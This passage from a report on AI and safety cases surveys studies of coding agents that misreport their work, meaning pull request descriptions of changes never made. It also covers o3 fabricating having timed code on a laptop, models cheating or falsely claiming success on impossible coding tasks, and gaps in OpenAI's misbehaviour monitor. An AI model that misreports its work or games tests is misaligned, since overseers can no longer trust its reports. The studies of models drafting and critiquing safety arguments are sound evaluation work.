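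Tests written from the requirement also depend on the requirement being clear. The pump's requirement specifies "any 60 minutes", which gives a tester a reason to try a period that doesn't begin on the hour. If it specified only "10 mg hourly", a model writing the program and another writing the tests without seeing the program might both take the phrase to mean a clock hour.

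## Records of what coding agents say about their own work

A coding agent that has written a program and its tests usually also describes what it did. On GitHub, this description accompanies the pull request, and the project's maintainers read it before they accept or reject the change. Pull request descriptions are probably the closest public equivalent of the justifications in a safety case. AIDev, a 2025 dataset, contains more than 900,000 pull requests by coding agents, so anyone can compare the agents' descriptions with the changes they made.

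### Comparing descriptions with changes

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, made this comparison for 23,247 pull requests by five agents. That is too many to read, so they gave each one a similarity score between 0 and 1:

s = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file type + 0.3 × task type

The scope component is high if the description's length is proportional to the amount of code changed. The file-type component is high if the agent changed the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests or documentation. The task-type component is high if the wording fits the kind of task, such as a bug fix or a new feature. File type has the most weight because it is the easiest to verify. For example, a description that mentions new tests is wrong if no test file has changed.

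Gong and colleagues called a pull request inconsistent if it scored below 0.61. A description that gets full marks for scope and task type but none for file type scores 0.6, so failing completely on file type is enough for a pull request to be called inconsistent.

Two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned, to choose the threshold and check the score. About three quarters of the pull requests the score flagged were clearly misaligned (precision 0.742), and it found just over half of the clearly misaligned ones (recall 0.548). The team also tried an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. It flagged 60% of the dataset, and only 8% of the pull requests it flagged in the hand-labelled sample were misaligned.

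The score flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%. The rate varied about twentyfold between agents.

| Agent | Pull requests | Flagged | Accepted if flagged | Accepted if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 8.7% | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 4.5% | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 0.9% | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 0.8% | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 0.4% | 45.5% | 58.3% |

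The Claude Code figures mean little, because only two of its pull requests were flagged.

Gong and colleagues then sorted 432 partially or clearly misaligned pull requests into eight types. In the most common type, at 45.4%, the agent described changes it had never made. Another 22.0% had descriptions that left out significant changes, and 18.8% had descriptions that consisted of placeholder or boilerplate text. A description of nonexistent changes is a misstated artefact, like the false claim that testers used worn batteries, and a reviewer can find it by checking the list of changed files.

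Many of these descriptions were probably not very convincing. In 74% of Copilot's cases, the description claimed a change that was never made. The paper advises reviewers to check that the change isn't empty and to look for markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress) or phrases like "I'm starting to work on it", which suggests that in some cases the agent announced a plan, opened a pull request and then failed to write the code. The description is then false, but a maintainer who opens the pull request will see at once that there is nothing to merge.

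Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Copilot accounts for much of this gap, since it produced 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests and maintainers accepted only eight of those. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62% and 82% (calculated from the paper's table). The association remained when Gong and colleagues controlled for agent, task type and change size. This doesn't establish that maintainers noticed the descriptions, because they may have rejected unfinished work that happened to come with a bad description.

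Flagged pull requests also took longer to merge, averaging 55.8 hours against 16.0 for the others. The breakdown by agent covers 112 of the 115 flagged pull requests that were merged. Those 112 averaged about 34 hours, so a few very slow merges probably account for much of the difference.

### Why 1.7% is not the rate of false justifications

Suppose an agent had submitted the infusion pump's two tests as a pull request, with the coverage sentence from the safety case as its description. The description mentions tests, the agent changed a test file, and the wording fits a testing task, so even if the scope component were zero, the score would be 0.7, well above the threshold. The score does not depend on whether the tests verify the limit or whether the code is correct.

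The score therefore works best on crude mismatches. It would also pass a pull request that added the test expecting a second 9 mg dose at 11:01, as long as the request described that test accurately.

The 1.7% figure is probably too low, even as a count of crude mismatches. The published precision and recall are consistent with a sample containing 42 clearly misaligned pull requests, of which the score flagged 23 and missed 19, along with 8 false alarms. If the score missed the same share of misaligned pull requests across the whole dataset, the true rate would be about 2.4%. But the sample overrepresented low-scoring pull requests, and most of the dataset scores high, where the misses occur. If unflagged pull requests were misaligned as often in the dataset as in the sample (19 in 569), the rate would be about 4.6%. Neither estimate is reliable, because the researchers deliberately spread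 the sample across the range of scores.

Both estimates also exclude partial misalignment, which Gong and colleagues counted as aligned when they calculated the 1.7%. Both depend on what two annotators could see when they compared a description with a change. The annotators could easily have labelled a description as aligned if the agent's reasoning about the program was wrong in a way that took an hour to uncover. The researchers acknowledge that their score may miss subtle mismatches and penalise short but accurate descriptions.

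### Descriptions that resemble the code

A second study of the same dataset appears to reach the opposite conclusion. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people. It measured how many words each description shared with the changed lines, and used two embedding models trained on code to estimate how similar the description and the changes were in meaning.

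Both agents' and people's descriptions shared few words with the code. Agents' descriptions scored slightly higher than people's on the measures of meaning, with a median of 0.938 against 0.935 on one model and 0.830 against 0.807 on the other. Ogenrwot and Businge conclude that agents describe their changes at least as consistently as people do. Gong and colleagues didn't compare agents with people, so their results can't show that misleading descriptions are unique to agents.

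Both results can be true. A median describes a typical pull request and would hardly change if one in sixty were badly wrong. Ogenrwot and Businge also looked only at merged pull requests. Maintainers never merged 291 of the 406 that Gong and colleagues flagged, so the comparison left out many of the worst descriptions.

The measure is also not very sensitive to error. On the first embedding model, the least similar of the agents' pull requests scored 0.72, and half scored between 0.914 and 0.961. An agent that wrote that the pump's code refuses a second dose after the hour would use almost the same words as one that wrote that the code delivers it, and would probably get almost the same score. Ogenrwot and Businge warn that similarity doesn't measure the quality of the code or how well a reviewer understands it. Their result suggests that agents write about the right subject, but it is little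 evidence that what they write is true.

### What acceptance records leave out

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code between February and April 2025 with 567 that the same developers made without it. Maintainers accepted 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the others. They merged 54.9% of the accepted Claude Code pull requests without further changes, compared with 58.5% of the other accepted ones. Nearly half of the revisions to the agent's work included bug fixes.

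The bug fixes show that reviewers and developers found real errors. But when a maintainer merges a pull request unchanged, GitHub's record is the same whether they checked every line or only read a clear description. Calculating the false acceptance rate requires a count of wrong items among everything the reviewer saw, and nobody has that count for these projects. One example Watanabe and colleagues give of useful work by an agent is a pull request that raised a project's test coverage from 70% to 94%. As with the pump, the higher coverage doesn't show whether the expected results were right.

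Maintainers merged 115 flagged pull requests in Gong and colleagues' data, but not all of these were false acceptances. The score flagged some by mistake, and in other cases a maintainer may have noticed a poor description but merged the change because the code was good.

Public records can show that coding agents misdescribe their work and in what ways, but not how often a convincing falsehood goes unnoticed, because a pull request with an undetected falsehood looks like any other merged one. Tracing later bug reports back to the original pull request descriptions would uncover some of these cases, but only those where someone eventually found the error.

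### Claims to have run code

A reader can compare a pull request's description with the code. But to check a statement about an action, such as "I ran the tests and they all passed", the reader needs a record of the action, which an ordinary chat may not include.

In 2025 Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 and found that it frequently claimed to have taken actions it had not taken, including many uses of a tool for running code. Transluce generated test conversations automatically and searched the transcripts with its own analysis software. In one exchange about how long a program took to run, o3 claimed to have timed it outside ChatGPT, on a 2021 MacBook Pro with 32 GB of memory, and copied the numbers across. It also gave the operating system and Python versions and added that no other heavy processes had been running. In another exchange, which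 began with a request for a random prime number, o3 invented actions and then explained away the inaccuracies. Transluce found similar behaviour in two related models, o1 and o3-mini.

A careful engineer would report these details after a real measurement. They make the claim more believable. Normally they would also make it easier to check, because someone could find the laptop and repeat the test, but here there was no laptop. Questioning the model only produced more detail, which fits the earlier argument that a model's second justification adds little to its first.

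Transluce deliberately looked for this behaviour in a model that is now old, so its cases don't show how often it happens in everyday use or in current systems. They do show what a false report of testing can look like. If the infusion pump's safety case contained "all tests passed on a clean build", a reviewer couldn't tell from the wording whether the model had run anything.

### Coding tasks with no honest solution

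Developers test for related behaviour by giving a model a coding task that can't be done, so the evaluator knows that any report of success is false. Two results of this kind from Bowkis and colleagues, cited in the theoretical argument above, were 45% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 29% for GPT-5.5, though the two figures measure different things.

The 45% figure refers to attempts to cheat the tests. Anthropic's evaluators also repeat the evaluation with an instruction not to cheat. The blog post *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* reproduces the results from the system card, the developer's report on the model.

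| Model | No instruction | Told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 27.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% |

Every rate is a multiple of 2.5%, which is consistent with 40 attempts per model. If so, 45% and 37.5% differ by only three attempts, and ranking the models by their default rates would be unwise. Opus 4.7's fall from 45% to 12.5% is much larger.

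An instruction doesn't always help, however. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview, gives results for impossible tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen. The instruction reduced Mythos Preview's cheating from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6 cheated more often with it (31.6%) than without it (24.0%). The summary also reports that Mythos Preview fabricated input data and cited sources it had not consulted, and either fault could easily end up in a justification.

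OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a test in which Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task. The model lied about having finished it 29% of the time, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. Apollo saw no deceptive actions in its other tests of covert behaviour.

An agent can cheat on tests without lying, for example by filling in the expected answers by hand and saying so. Giving up and reporting success doesn't cheat the tests, but it is a lie and is closer to a false justification, so 29% is the more relevant figure for a safety case. However, "lied" is the evaluators' word and doesn't establish what the model believed. Bowkis and colleagues cite both numbers to support the view that such behaviour gets worse as tasks get harder. That may well be right, but neither number comes with a rate for easier tasks, so they can't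 show a trend.

Developers also make mistakes in reporting these tests. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 records that the company corrected its numbers for impossible coding tasks on 2 September 2025, after publishing the correct ones in another document on 5 August. A safety case that cited the original numbers in June would have contained an error.

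Published findings on newer models are harder to compare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released in September, reports that the model is less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it has completed a task. This finding comes from an automated audit and can't be converted into a rate for impossible tasks. Anthropic also found that the model was less honest under pressure, more often following instructions to assert something it knew to be false if it judged the harm to be low.

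Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes a different problem, a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. A safety case is more likely to contain errors of this kind than false reports of impossible tasks, because the answer might be right and nothing in the text would give the reader a reason to check it.

Cheating can also distort the measurements that developers cite as evidence. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that METR's estimate for that OpenAI model is either 11 or 270 hours, depending on how METR counts the cheating. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, so the higher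 estimate would be unstable anyway. Still, it would make it much harder to argue in a safety case that the model is incapable of long projects.

### Reports from real coding sessions

Impossible tasks are rare in ordinary work, so OpenAI has also looked at its own employees' use of coding agents. To assess GPT-5.5, it cut recorded sessions off partway and had both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Thinking continue them with simulated tools. A separate monitor model then rated each continuation for misbehaviour on a scale from 0 to 4.

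Nearly everything the monitor found was of low severity. Level 3 occurred in 0.01% of cases for both models, and level 4 never occurred. GPT-5.5 did somewhat worse overall, and one of the significant increases was in acting as though existing work was its own. This matters because an agent that treats somebody else's tests as its own can't be relied on to report where the tests' expected results came from.

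OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that GPT-5.6 goes beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that, in about one in 400 tasks drawn from OpenAI employees' work, GPT-5.6 Sol took an action that a sensible user would probably not expect and would firmly oppose. OpenAI's examples include making up research results and uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service. Made-up results must be rarer than 1 in 400, since they are only part of this behaviour, but OpenAI's employees and customers give these agents so many tasks that there could still be many cases.

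These rates depend on what the monitor can recognise. When OpenAI tested the monitor it used for GPT-5.5 on 21 real transcripts that people had labelled level 3, it rated them level 3 or higher 97.6% of the time. On 63 borderline transcripts, the figure was 69%. To test how well it detects unfamiliar misbehaviour, OpenAI also removed the description of each kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions in turn. The monitor then rated fewer than half of the level 3 cases as level 3, but 95% as level 2 or above. People at OpenAI mainly review levels 3 and 4, so they could miss an unfamiliar kind of false report even when the monitor had partly detected it. OpenAI is developing further checks to send unusual lower-level cases to a person.

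The recall test included only transcripts that somebody had already recognised as bad or borderline, so it would have left out any invented test result that had convinced both the employee and the monitor.

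## Studies of models that write or criticise safety arguments

In the examples so far, a false justification gets into a safety case because somebody cites a model's tests, code or description of its work. Researchers have also asked models to write safety cases, or to look for weaknesses in ones that people wrote. Graydon and Lehman surveyed this research at NASA to find out how much scientific support the enthusiasm for it had (*Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, slides for their May 2025 talk).

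They found 14 works. Seven proposed using models to generate safety arguments or parts of them, six to generate defeaters, and four to translate parts of an argument into a form that other software can analyse. Some proposed more than one use. Four of the 14 were workshop papers, four were preprints and two were theses, so the field was still young. Only eight studied whether the method worked.

### How researchers tested the models

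Four of the works quizzed a model on safety case notation. One quiz had 13 factual questions, such as whether an element can have several children, and six questions that required a small diagram. The answers are in manuals available online, so a model can get them right by repeating its training data.

Knowing the notation is also a small part of writing or criticising a safety argument. Graydon and Lehman show Google's automatic summary for a search about safety cases for "PES", which presumably meant programmable electronic systems. The summary described claims, evidence and arguments reasonably well, but it treated PES as personal protective equipment and discussed masks, gloves and full body suits.

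Six studies checked whether a model could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had already written. The examples came from papers published before the models' training cut-off dates, so the models might have seen the answers. The examples were also small academic ones that leave out much of what aviation standards require of a real safety case. Some researchers reported that a model didn't produce the "right number" of defeaters, and Graydon and Lehman reasonably ask what that number would be.

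Other studies compared several models, or several ways of prompting one, against the same kind of human-written example. These comparisons help someone who has already decided to use a model choose the best one. But the best of four models could still be inadequate, and a flawed example makes the comparison less reliable.

Graydon and Lehman conclude that nobody had shown that these methods work. They found no evidence of an ability that generalises to full safety arguments in any domain. This finding concerns the quality of the studies, so a better study could still show that models do these tasks well.

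### Supervising instead of writing

People who propose such tools usually add that an engineer will check the output. Graydon and Lehman object that supervising is a different task from writing, and that nobody knows how well people supervise.

In the infusion pump example, an engineer who writes the justification has to work out why two tests should be enough, and might notice that neither test crosses the hour. An engineer who supervises a model starts with a finished sentence about branch coverage and has to notice that something is missing from it. Evidence that engineers are good at writing justifications wouldn't show that they are good at supervising a model that writes them.

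Six of the 14 works gave cost as a motive, but most of the cost of a safety case comes from gathering data and thinking about it. Graydon and Lehman argue that automating the typing would save little, and that a ready-made draft could tempt people to skimp on the thinking. Twelve works gave human fallibility as a motive. That shows people need help, but a checklist of common defeaters or a set of argument templates could also provide it. A fair trial would compare the model with those alternatives as well as with unaided people.

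Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, starts from the same human weakness and is more open to automation. He distinguishes people who produce good safety cases because they struggle from those who do so despite struggling. A tool that removes the struggle will do harm if the struggle is what makes the argument good, but could help if it is just an obstacle. He thinks engineers should, for now, justify using AI, but may in future have to justify not using it.

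Parasoft, which sells software testing tools, responded to the NASA work by defending the use of models for drafting, provided that developers restrict them to verifiable sources. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the restriction is sensible and would probably prevent many misstated artefacts. It wouldn't have prevented the pump's coverage sentence, which came from an accurate coverage report.

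### A generated safety case for a self-driving system

Baidu Apollo is open-source software for self-driving cars. One of its components predicts where nearby vehicles and pedestrians will go next. In *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, Odu, Belle and Wang wrote a safety case for this component by hand, then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write one for comparison.

For the handwritten version, the researchers listed five functions of the component, such as predicting an obstacle's future position. They put the word "wrongly" in front of each function to get five malfunctions, and from these they derived four safety goals, such as preventing collisions at intersections. They then filled in three argument templates from AMLAS, a published method for machine-learning components. Two of the researchers reviewed and refined the diagram, which then had 38 elements.

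GPT-4o wrote its safety case five times under each of two conditions. In the first, it received only a short request for a safety case. In the second, it also received the combined argument template, rules for interpreting it, a worked example from another system, and facts about Apollo that the researchers had assembled while writing their own version. The table shows how closely the results resembled the researchers' version, on scales where 1 is the highest score.

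| Measure | Short request | Full material |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match of text | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| Overlap of short word sequences (BLEU) | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.21 | 0.82 |

GPT-4o could evidently put supplied facts into a supplied template. The scores measure only how similar its version was to the researchers' own, so readers can't tell from them which of its statements about Apollo were right or wrong. Odu and colleagues had asked whether a model could outperform human experts, but they couldn't answer that question with this method either. If GPT-4o had identified a hazard that the researchers missed, the extra text would have lowered its score by making its version less similar to theirs.

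The handwritten case is also a doubtful standard, although a model that reproduced it word for word would have got a perfect score. The case assumes that every obstacle is a vehicle or a pedestrian and that all obstacles act independently, although drivers usually brake when a pedestrian steps into the road. It requires the component to predict positions with an average error of no more than one millimetre, which seems unattainable for traffic. It also leaves out the log of the component's erroneous behaviour, because the researchers assumed that nobody had detected any.

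Odu and colleagues acknowledge that Apollo's developers had not reviewed their safety case. They plan a study in which people assess the generated versions directly, which would be much more informative.

### Comparing human and model arguments as graphs

Text similarity does not measure how the parts of an argument fit together. A model could write all the right claims but attach evidence to the wrong claims. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026) therefore treats each safety case as a graph, with its elements as nodes and the arrows between them as edges.

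They paired elements of the human-written cases with elements of GPT-4o's versions and calculated the share of human elements that had a match. They then used an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, to measure how closely GPT-4o's connections between the paired elements matched those in the human-written cases.

| Source of the cases | Human elements with a partner | Agreement on connections (F1) |
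|---|---|---|
| Sivakumar and colleagues | 99.0% | 0.18 |
| Odu and colleagues' earlier collection | 75.3% | 0.50 |

Ikhwantri and Marijan conclude that models capture the content of a safety case more reliably than its structure. These numbers are weak support for that conclusion, though it may be true. Their formula pairs elements to maximise total similarity, with no minimum for any one pair, so even very different elements can be paired. The share of human elements with a partner therefore depends mainly on how many elements the model wrote. In the second collection, GPT-4o's cases had 17 elements on average and the human cases had 24, a ratio of 71%, which is close to the reported 75.3%. In the first, GPT-4o's cases were longer than the human ones, so almost every human element could have a partner. The average text similarity was only 0.04 in one collection and 0.11 in the other.

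Poor pairs would also lower the score for connections, even if both arguments were well built. The original collections contained no connections for the model-written cases. Ikhwantri and Marijan had GPT-4o add them afterwards, so the score partly reflects how well GPT-4o did this.

Ikhwantri and Marijan also trained programs to tell from a graph whether a person or a model had written it. The best ones were right on 70 of 72 test cases (97.2%). Labelling every case as model-written would have given 84.7%. But 39 of the 46 human-written cases in the study came from a single drone project that used a different tree format, while all 217 model-written cases used GSN, so the programs may have learned to recognise the drone project. They suggest that the programs may instead have detected traces of how GPT-4o had added the connections. They don't claim that identifying who wrote an argument establishes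 whether it is valid.

### Kinds of defeater

Instead of writing an argument, a model can attack one that people have written. Safety engineers classify defeaters by what they attack.

| Kind | What it attacks | Example for the infusion pump |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Doses at 10:59 and 11:01 would give the patient 18 mg in two minutes |
| Undermining | The evidence | Somebody measured the coverage on an older version of the code |
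| Undercutting | The step from the evidence to the claim | Both tests keep their doses within one clock hour, so a faulty program could also pass them |

An undercutting defeater is the natural response to an unsupported step. A reviewer who raises one accepts that the tests passed and that coverage is 100%, and doesn't have to show that the pump is dangerous. An undermining defeater is the natural response to a misstated artefact. Not everyone uses all three terms. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes an extension of the GSN standard that has only rebuttal and undercutting defeaters.

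In eliminative argumentation, engineers build a safety case by listing defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false, and trying to eliminate each one with evidence or a design change. Viger (2025) explains in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* that confidence increases as engineers deal with the defeaters, and any they can't deal with stay in the case as residual risks. This counteracts confirmation bias, the habit of looking only for support. Gohar and Lutz illustrate this bias with the crash of a Nimrod military aircraft.

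Engineers can eliminate only the doubts that somebody has thought of. If nobody on the pump project thinks of the hour boundary, the engineers could resolve every defeater listed in the safety case and still leave the fault in the code. A model that suggested the missing doubt would be valuable even if many of its other suggestions were useless.

### Models that suggest defeaters

CoDefeater, the 2024 method from Gohar and Lutz's team, used GPT-3.5, which is now very old. The team prompted the model to act as an expert safety analyst and gave it one claim at a time, with no other information about the system. They tested this on two safety cases with human-written lists of defeaters. One was for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, from damage by its own beams, and had 61 claims and 103 defeaters. The other was for the drone battery mentioned earlier,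 and had 6 claims and 20 defeaters.

In both cases, GPT-3.5 fully matched more than half of the human defeaters and partly matched more than a third. It missed 17 of the 123 altogether. Graydon and Lehman's objection about training data applies to the collider case but is weaker for the drone case, which the team had only recently written. However, the drone test was small, and the ways a battery can fail are common knowledge.

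The defeaters that GPT-3.5 missed are more relevant to the pump than those it matched. It had trouble with defeaters that questioned an unstated assumption. For instance, one claim concerned a system that monitors a 10 MHz signal and shuts down the beam if the signal disappears. Human analysts had asked whether that was the right signal to monitor, but GPT-3.5's output didn't include this question. For the pump, the corresponding question is whether the code counts the hour intended in the requirement.

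When the researchers asked for more defeaters for the drone, GPT-3.5 gave five plausible ones that weren't on their list. One was that the drone might have to keep dodging interference such as bird attacks, which do happen. The model also produced redundant and far-fetched ideas, including defeaters about budget constraints. The study doesn't give the proportion of useless suggestions, so we can't tell how much work an analyst would have to do to find the five plausible ones.

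Viger's slides provide some of the missing figures. They describe AI-EA, a method that a University of Toronto team developed with partners including General Motors and Critical Systems Labs. Three reviewers assessed 171 model-generated defeaters for concrete information about what the doubt was, where in the argument it applied and why it mattered. One defeater that provides all three is that a cruise control system's safety case doesn't consider incorrect sensor inputs, which would leave the test objectives behind a particular claim incomplete.

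About 52% of the generated defeaters were concrete in all three respects, and about 5% were too irrelevant or incoherent to fix. Viger's team recognise that a concrete defeater isn't necessarily useful, so they also had eight practitioners use AI-EA while developing safety cases.

The practitioners added about 32% of the generated defeaters to their safety cases. About 23% of the defeaters in the study came only from people and about 30% only from the model, so neither could replace the other. The practitioners found the model particularly useful as a check after they had made a first attempt themselves.

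The 32% figure is more informative than a similarity score, because the practitioners judged whether each defeater belonged in the case they were working on. But it shows only that they thought the defeaters were worth adding. The study was small, and the slides don't include the comparison Graydon and Lehman would want, with practitioners who had a checklist or more time. Critical Systems Labs has since added defeater generation to its own safety case software, so it has an interest in the result.

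Graydon and Lehman also question what defeaters add to ordinary hazard analysis. Many published examples are component failures, such as a loss of power, which a hazard analysis should already include. Two of CoDefeater's five new defeaters for the drone are unexpected power drains. An undercutting defeater about the pump's tests would concern the argument instead, so it might not appear in an analysis of how the pump could fail.

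### Four models as reviewers

A reviewer's job is broader than suggesting defeaters. Yu and colleagues had four models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, review existing safety and security arguments against four criteria from the GSN standard:

- whether a reader can follow how the evidence relates to the main claim;
- whether the structure is correct, without circular arguments or unsupported claims;
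- whether the argument is complete and unambiguous;
- whether the argument is convincing, and what could defeat it.

The four arguments included the handwritten Baidu Apollo case and one for a pump that delivers painkillers on request, like the invented pump in the worked example. Each model reviewed each argument against one criterion at a time, using three prompts. The simplest prompt only described the task. The second added instructions to list each issue, describe it and suggest a solution, and the longest also included an example of a review by a person. Five runs of every combination produced 960 reviews.

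One of the researchers rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) for informativeness, coherence and usefulness. Informativeness meant how concrete the review's explanations were, and coherence meant how free it was of invented or nonsensical statements. The table shows the published scores for the longest prompt, averaged over the four criteria.

| Model | Informativeness | Coherence | Usefulness |
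|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.6 |

Yu and colleagues describe the reviews as usually coherent, useful and informative, with room for improvement. The gap between the first and last columns suggests a less favourable reading, because the reviews were specific much more often than they were helpful. Their specificity is unsurprising, since the prompt required a description and a suggested solution for every issue. With the simplest prompt, the comments tended to be generic, and usefulness ranged from 3.4 for DeepSeek-R1 to 4.4 for GPT-4o.

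DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini both reviewed the safety case for the painkiller pump, which claimed that overinfusion "is mitigated" but gave nothing to support this. Both models flagged the gap, and DeepSeek-R1 recommended adding evidence, such as test results for the pump. Gemini also flagged the claim about underinfusion as unsupported, although it did have supporting evidence. The two claims had the same label, G3, and Yu and colleagues think this duplication caused the error.

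The models also missed elements that a short conventional program could find. They often failed to list all the elements that shared a label, although they usually found at least half, and they overlooked some elements that the diagram marked as unfinished. In other reviews, the models cited elements that didn't exist, or objected to references to outside documents that the researchers hadn't given them. An assessor who had those documents would know that the objections were wrong.

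The models also graded the arguments from 1 to 5. Their average grades were fairly similar, between 2.5 and 3.75, but they didn't agree on which arguments deserved which grades. Fleiss' kappa ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Citing such a grade in a safety case would therefore provide almost no evidence of the case's quality.

Yu and colleagues had no agreed list of the real flaws in each argument, so they couldn't calculate what share the models found. The empty space under the overinfusion claim was also a relatively easy flaw to find. If somebody had filled it with a sentence about branch coverage, the reviewer would have had the harder task of recognising that the sentence didn't support the claim. One of DeepSeek-R1's defeaters for Baidu Apollo suggests that this could be difficult. The defeater was that the operational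 testing logs might be inadequate if they didn't cover all design and operational scenarios. That is true of almost any testing log, and DeepSeek-R1 didn't name a missing scenario.

### What happens when the model is wrong

The studies of models that criticise safety arguments are somewhat better than the studies of models that write them, since practitioners at least tried the defeaters on safety cases they were developing. But the main advantage of using a model as a critic is that its errors do less damage. Viger points out that an invented defeater creates "false doubt rather than false confidence".

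His example is an engineer who asks whether a car's automatic braking is safe at night. The model answers that it is, because the car has infrared sensors, but the car has none. If that answer goes into the safety case, it could hide a serious hazard. If the model had instead made the same mistake in a defeater, such as "unless dirt blocks the infrared sensors," the engineer would look for the sensors, find none and delete the defeater. The error would have taken a few minutes to fix, and might even have made the engineer wonder how the car does detect obstacles at night.

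False doubts can still take up a lot of time. If a team spends ten minutes on each of 300 suggested defeaters and keeps a third of them, the rejected ones take more than 33 hours. That may be worthwhile for a pump that could kill someone. However, people who have just rejected ten bad suggestions may reject the eleventh without thinking, and that could be the one about the hour boundary. False doubts can also harm patients, because some will be left in pain if engineers lower the pump's limit in response to a mistaken defeater.

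A defeater that a model misses is more dangerous than one it invents. If a safety case states that engineers resolved every defeater a model found, it relies on the thoroughness of the model's search, as it would with a model's list of hazards. GPT-3.5's trouble with unstated assumptions shows how such a search could miss the most important defeater. A good defeater is a reason to lower confidence in a claim, but a model's failure to find one is only a weak reason to raise confidence until someone has measured how many known defeaters the model misses on similar systems.

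The advantage also disappears if the model writes the replies to its own defeaters, because a reply such as "the tests cover both branches, so the limit holds" is itself a justification and can be convincing but wrong.

All the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well find defeaters that these missed. Viger's practitioners recommend that engineers write the argument first and have the model criticise it afterwards, which would be sensible with a stronger model too. That way, engineers still have to do the thinking that Graydon and Lehman worry about losing, and the model's suggestions can't limit what they look for on their first attempt.

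## What a false justification does to a safety case: analysis and case reports

The damage a false justification does depends on where it sits in the argument. A claim with other, independent support may still hold, but one without it fails, along with every higher-level claim that depends on it.

### How doubt accumulates

Some claims need every one of their sub-claims. A pump is safe only if its makers have controlled over-delivery, battery failure and every other serious hazard. Suppose there are 20 such sub-claims, each 99% likely to be true and independent of the others. (The numbers in this calculation and the ones below are invented.) The chance that all 20 are true is

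0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

If an assessor is 99% sure of each of 20 independent sub-claims, there is still a nearly one in five chance that at least one is wrong. To be 99% sure of the whole, the assessor would need to be about 99.95% sure of each. If the justification for one sub-claim is unsound and the assessor should be only 50% sure of it, confidence in the whole drops to 41%, and even perfect evidence for the other 19 would raise it only to 50%.

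The assumption of independence makes little difference here. The chance that all 20 sub-claims are true lies between 80% and 99%, no matter how they depend on each other. If the sub-claims share a cause of error, the chance moves towards 99%, because the errors then tend to occur together.

Independence matters far more when a claim has several pieces of evidence and any one of them would be enough. If there are three and each fails 10% of the time, all three fail together only 0.1% of the time. But suppose that all three rest on one assumption with a 5% chance of being false, and that each still fails 10% of the time when the assumption is true. The chance that all three fail is then

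0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.051

That is about fifty times higher. Each piece now fails slightly more often, 14.5% of the time overall, but this explains very little of the increase. If the overall rate were held at 10%, all three would still fail together 5.0% of the time. More evidence of the same kind doesn't help much, since ten pieces would still all fail together 5.0% of the time.

### One misreading in three documents

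When one model writes the code, the tests and the justification, its reading of the requirement is a shared assumption of this kind. Suppose the model takes the infusion pump's limit of 10 mg in any 60 minutes to mean 10 mg per clock hour. Its code resets the total on the hour, its tests check for the reset, and its justification describes the result as the hourly limit. An assessor who sees that all three agree may count them as three reasons for confidence, although they all come from one misreading.

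Suppose the chance of that misreading is 5%, and the program passes a test with doses on both sides of the hour. If the same model wrote the test with the same reading, the program would pass whether the reading was right or wrong, so the chance of a misreading after a pass is still 5%. If a second author wrote the test from the requirement, with an independent 5% chance of misreading it the same way, both would make the mistake 0.25% of the time. The chance that the program is wrong after a pass would then be about 0.3%.

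A fresh session with the same model is better than continuing the old one. In the Python experiment described earlier, models detected more of the hard faults when the faulty program wasn't already in the conversation. But a fresh session uses the same weights and may misread the same phrase. A model from another company probably learned from much of the same public text. Human testers aren't automatically independent either, because an engineer who reads the justification first may adopt its interpretation of "hourly".

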